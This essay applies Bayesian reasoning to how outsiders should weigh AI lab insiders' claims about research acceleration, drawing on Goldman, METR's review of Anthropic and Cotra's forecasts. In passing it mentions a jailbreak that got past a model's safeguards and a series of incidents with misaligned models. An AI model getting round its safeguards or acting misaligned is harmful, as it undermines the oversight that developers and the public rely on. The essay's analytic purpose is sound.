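Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can say today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. People who know no astronomy can therefore recognise a good astronomer after a few correct predictions. Lab staff can build a record of predicting the next model's abilities within months, but a record of predicting the economy takes years. A record on abilities is a poor substitute for one on the economy. Epoch AI's survey respondents predicted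 several test scores well but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement by assessing the experts. That is a serious problem for someone who must choose which expert to believe. But an outsider can also become somewhat more confident in a claim without accepting it, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much more.

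### How far one statement should move a belief

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has doubled a lab's research speed. An employee then says that it has. Employees would say this 90% of the time if it were true, but their enthusiasm for the model would lead them to say it 60% of the time even if it were false.

Across 100 hypothetical labs in this situation, the model has doubled research speed at 30, and employees say so at 27 of them. Employees at 42 of the other 70 labs also claim a doubling, though none has occurred. The outsider hears the claim at 69 labs, and it is true at 27 of them, or 39%. If employees made the false claim at only 7 of the 70 labs without a doubling (10%), the outsider would hear it at 34 labs, and it would be true at 27 of them, or 79%.

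The same calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the enthusiastic employee, it is 90/60, or 1.5.

| What the outsider hears | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
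|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic employee says yes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Enthusiastic employee says no | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Careful employee says yes | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| Careful employee says no | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 5% |

A "no" from the enthusiast shifts the outsider's view more than a "yes" would, because it is more surprising. In the cheap-talk model, too, a message against the speaker's bias is more informative.

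Both employees are equally likely to report a real doubling, so the difference between 39% and 79% comes only from how often each would report a doubling that hadn't happened. Nobody has measured that rate for lab staff. Anthropic checked early claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions and found that all were overstated in some way, which suggests the rate is high in a model's first weeks. Staff who answer a precise question after months of use might do better. If they reported a doubling in 30% of the cases where none had happened, an outsider's belief would rise to 56%.

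### Ten colleagues or one impression

If ten employees all say that research has doubled in speed, an outsider who treats their reports as independent will multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, which raises belief from 30% to 96%. But if all ten are repeating one person's impression of an internal demonstration, belief should rise only from 30% to 39%. The other nine reports add nothing, because those employees would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

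Goldman makes this point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, hearing the followers agree gives a novice no further reason to believe the guru. Even a colleague who repeats only 80% of the first speaker's claims adds no evidence by agreeing, if the colleague repeats them regardless of whether they are true. The agreement is evidence only if the colleague would have been less likely to agree with a false claim.

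Real colleagues probably fall between independent witnesses and followers. Suppose that, after the first employee speaks, each of the other nine would agree 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. If all nine agree, an outsider's belief in the claim rises from 39% to only 51%.

A colleague can add evidence by reaching the same view independently, for instance by timing a different set of experiments. Goldman also counts agreement from someone who hears the first person's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none. A colleague who reacts with an emoji on Slack may have done neither.

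Outsiders also need to know how many insiders disagreed. If eight of ten independent employees say yes and two say no, belief should rise only to 41%, about the same as after a single yes. An outsider who hears only from the eight would reach 92%.

News reports can also make a single source look like several that agree. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) was a wire story about METR's assessment, which other outlets covered too. Someone who read about the assessment in three outlets had only one piece of evidence, based largely on records that Anthropic had supplied.

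Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent enough to add anything. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. He thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objected that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

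The lack of power matters more for enforcing rules than for deciding what to believe. The social ties matter for belief because people who share an office may share assumptions about AI. But METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, so it did not simply adopt Anthropic's views. METR's agreement that research has sped up deserves real weight, though less than agreement from economists who had seen the same records and had no ties to the labs.

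### When the evidence stays secret

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can have good grounds for thinking an expert has good reasons without knowing what they are.

Some evidence is hard to share because nobody can put it into words. *Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, offers an argument about such evidence on behalf of the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. The argument is that philosophers disagree about important questions, and the reasons they can communicate don't adequately explain why, so some of their beliefs must rest on grounds they can't communicate.

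But both sides can claim such grounds. An engineer may feel that a model has good research judgement, while a professor feels equally strongly that something is missing. The engineer's feeling deserves more weight if only the engineer has used the model, but less if the question is whether the model will transform medicine, which neither has observed.

Other evidence is secret only because a company won't release it, so a third person could still be allowed to examine it. Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and expects that seeing Anthropic's records would either raise that to 80% or lower it to 10%. Their 30% is consistent with this only if they think the increase has a two in seven chance. If a reviewer who started with similar doubts and weighs evidence similarly reads the records and moves to 80%, the outsider should move most of the way there too, even without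 seeing the records.

Mowshowitz made a similar argument about METR's assessment. He said outsiders could have used the public warnings of people who already had the secret information to predict their own reaction to it. But people who saw the same information and found it unremarkable had less reason to post about it. METR is a better guide because it set out to report its conclusion whatever it found.

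Mowshowitz also took METR to be implying that the redacted case was stronger than the public one. But METR's estimate of about two already includes what its staff saw, so raising it because secret evidence exists would count that evidence twice.

Outside review works much worse when the reviewer can't show its reasons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of AI research and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Outsiders would still have to trust that a reviewer wasn't lying, but they could judge the reasoning themselves and notice if a company had chosen a friendly reviewer.

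Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this in its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. She wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the report was about as good as her own. METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, so its readers could not interpret it as well as someone who had seen the full version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena that version. If legislators kept it secret, they could check METR's judgement without giving Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

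### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the person or company making it. Suppose an insider would lose money or a job by admitting that research has doubled in speed. Many insiders would keep quiet even if it were true, and almost nobody would risk that harm to make a false claim. If insiders would make the admission, say, 50% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 10, and an outsider's belief in the claim should rise from 30% to 81%.

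The enthusiastic employee was more likely to report a real doubling, at 90%, but their report raised belief in a doubling only to 39%. A reluctant witness is more convincing because they are much less likely to report a doubling that didn't happen.

Whether a warning is against the speaker's interest depends on what the speaker would lose if the audience believed it and acted on it. Suppose the same admission also attracts investors, so that insiders would make it 70% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The admission would then raise an outsider's belief to only 43%, hardly more than the enthusiast's claim does.

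Anthropic's warnings about Mythos are a difficult case. In June 2026, Masnick wrote on the technology site Techdirt that they fell somewhere between superb marketing and appropriate caution. By then the US government had put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had shut off access to both shortly after releasing them. The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which the government had heard about from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

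So a company can lose a great deal if officials think its models are dangerous. But this doesn't make the April warnings much more credible, because a possible loss affects what people say only if they foresee it. A company that gives the same warning after June 2026 knows that the government may take its product off the market, so its warning is better evidence.

A company's public statement can be hard to interpret because it reaches both regulators and investors, and outsiders may not be able to tell whose reaction the company cared about more. A sceptic's concession is often easier to interpret. If a professor known for calling AI overhyped examined a lab's records and agreed that its pace had doubled, the professor would have little to gain from lying.

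### What insiders do

Actions can be better evidence than words because they usually involve more risk or sacrifice, but they also have more possible explanations. ABC News reported that Anthropic sped up its research while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. He may not have meant it. But he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and someone can sincerely want that while refusing to fall behind by slowing down alone.

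According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. Lost training time is expensive, so a real slowdown would be good evidence that executives took the danger seriously. But outsiders know about it mainly from the companies' own announcements, so the reported slowdown is weaker evidence until someone checks the training records.

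When a company such as OpenAI spends heavily on AI agents, that suggests its executives expect a return. But much of the money comes from investors, and executives who fear their rivals might spend heavily even if they thought the plan had only a one-in-five chance of working.

Hiring is harder to interpret, because a lab might recruit heavily whether it expects little from AI or is already gaining a lot from it. A lab that expected AI to replace its researchers within a year would have little reason to recruit people who need a year to become useful. But if AI makes each researcher several times as productive, hiring another becomes more attractive.

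People who resign over a danger give up a salary and access to the models, which suggests they believe what they say. Others leave because they are tired, or because a rival has offered them more money. Someone who leaves to start an AI company may be as optimistic about the technology as the colleagues who stay. An outsider should also compare the number who left with the number who had the same information and stayed, though some who stayed may have needed the income.

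Giving up shares is probably the strongest of these signals. Anyone who risked their equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's old exit agreement was very likely sincere, but their forecast could still be wrong. The sacrifice is also smaller for someone who is already rich. Outsiders can learn much less from someone selling shares, because an employee with most of their savings in one company has good reason to sell some even if they expect the price to rise.

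### Claims that outsiders can use

An insider's claim is most useful if it includes a quantity, a date and a way to check the result. Cotra complains that companies' claims about risk are too vague to verify or disprove. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is better than most, since it specifies a doubling relative to a stated period. But it doesn't specify how to measure the doubling, and the choice of method made a large difference to METR's estimate, so two honest analysts could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

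A more usable claim would be that the score of Anthropic's best internal model on AECI, the company's capabilities index, will rise by at least 12 points between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The score would rise by about 7.5 points at the pace before October 2025 (about 15 points a year) and by about 14.5 points at the newer pace (about 29 points a year). METR could agree on the exact version of the index in advance and later announce only whether the score had risen by at least 12 points, so Anthropic would not have to publish it. The result would not show whether AI had caused the rise, which would need a separate claim.

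Cotra (2026) gives a real example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of about 15 to 40 hours. Within two months METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

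She could make that judgement in public because she had written down numbers. Her forecast also shows why the method of checking has to stay fixed. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to her original median, but this was on METR's newer tasks, so the figure can't show whether she was right in January or in March. If a test might change before a forecast can be checked, the forecast should say how it will be checked in that case.

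Insiders can make such forecasts without breaking confidentiality. An employee could publish a digital fingerprint of a forecast now and reveal the text after the model's release. The employee would also have to commit to revealing every forecast, because otherwise they could publish fingerprints of ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.
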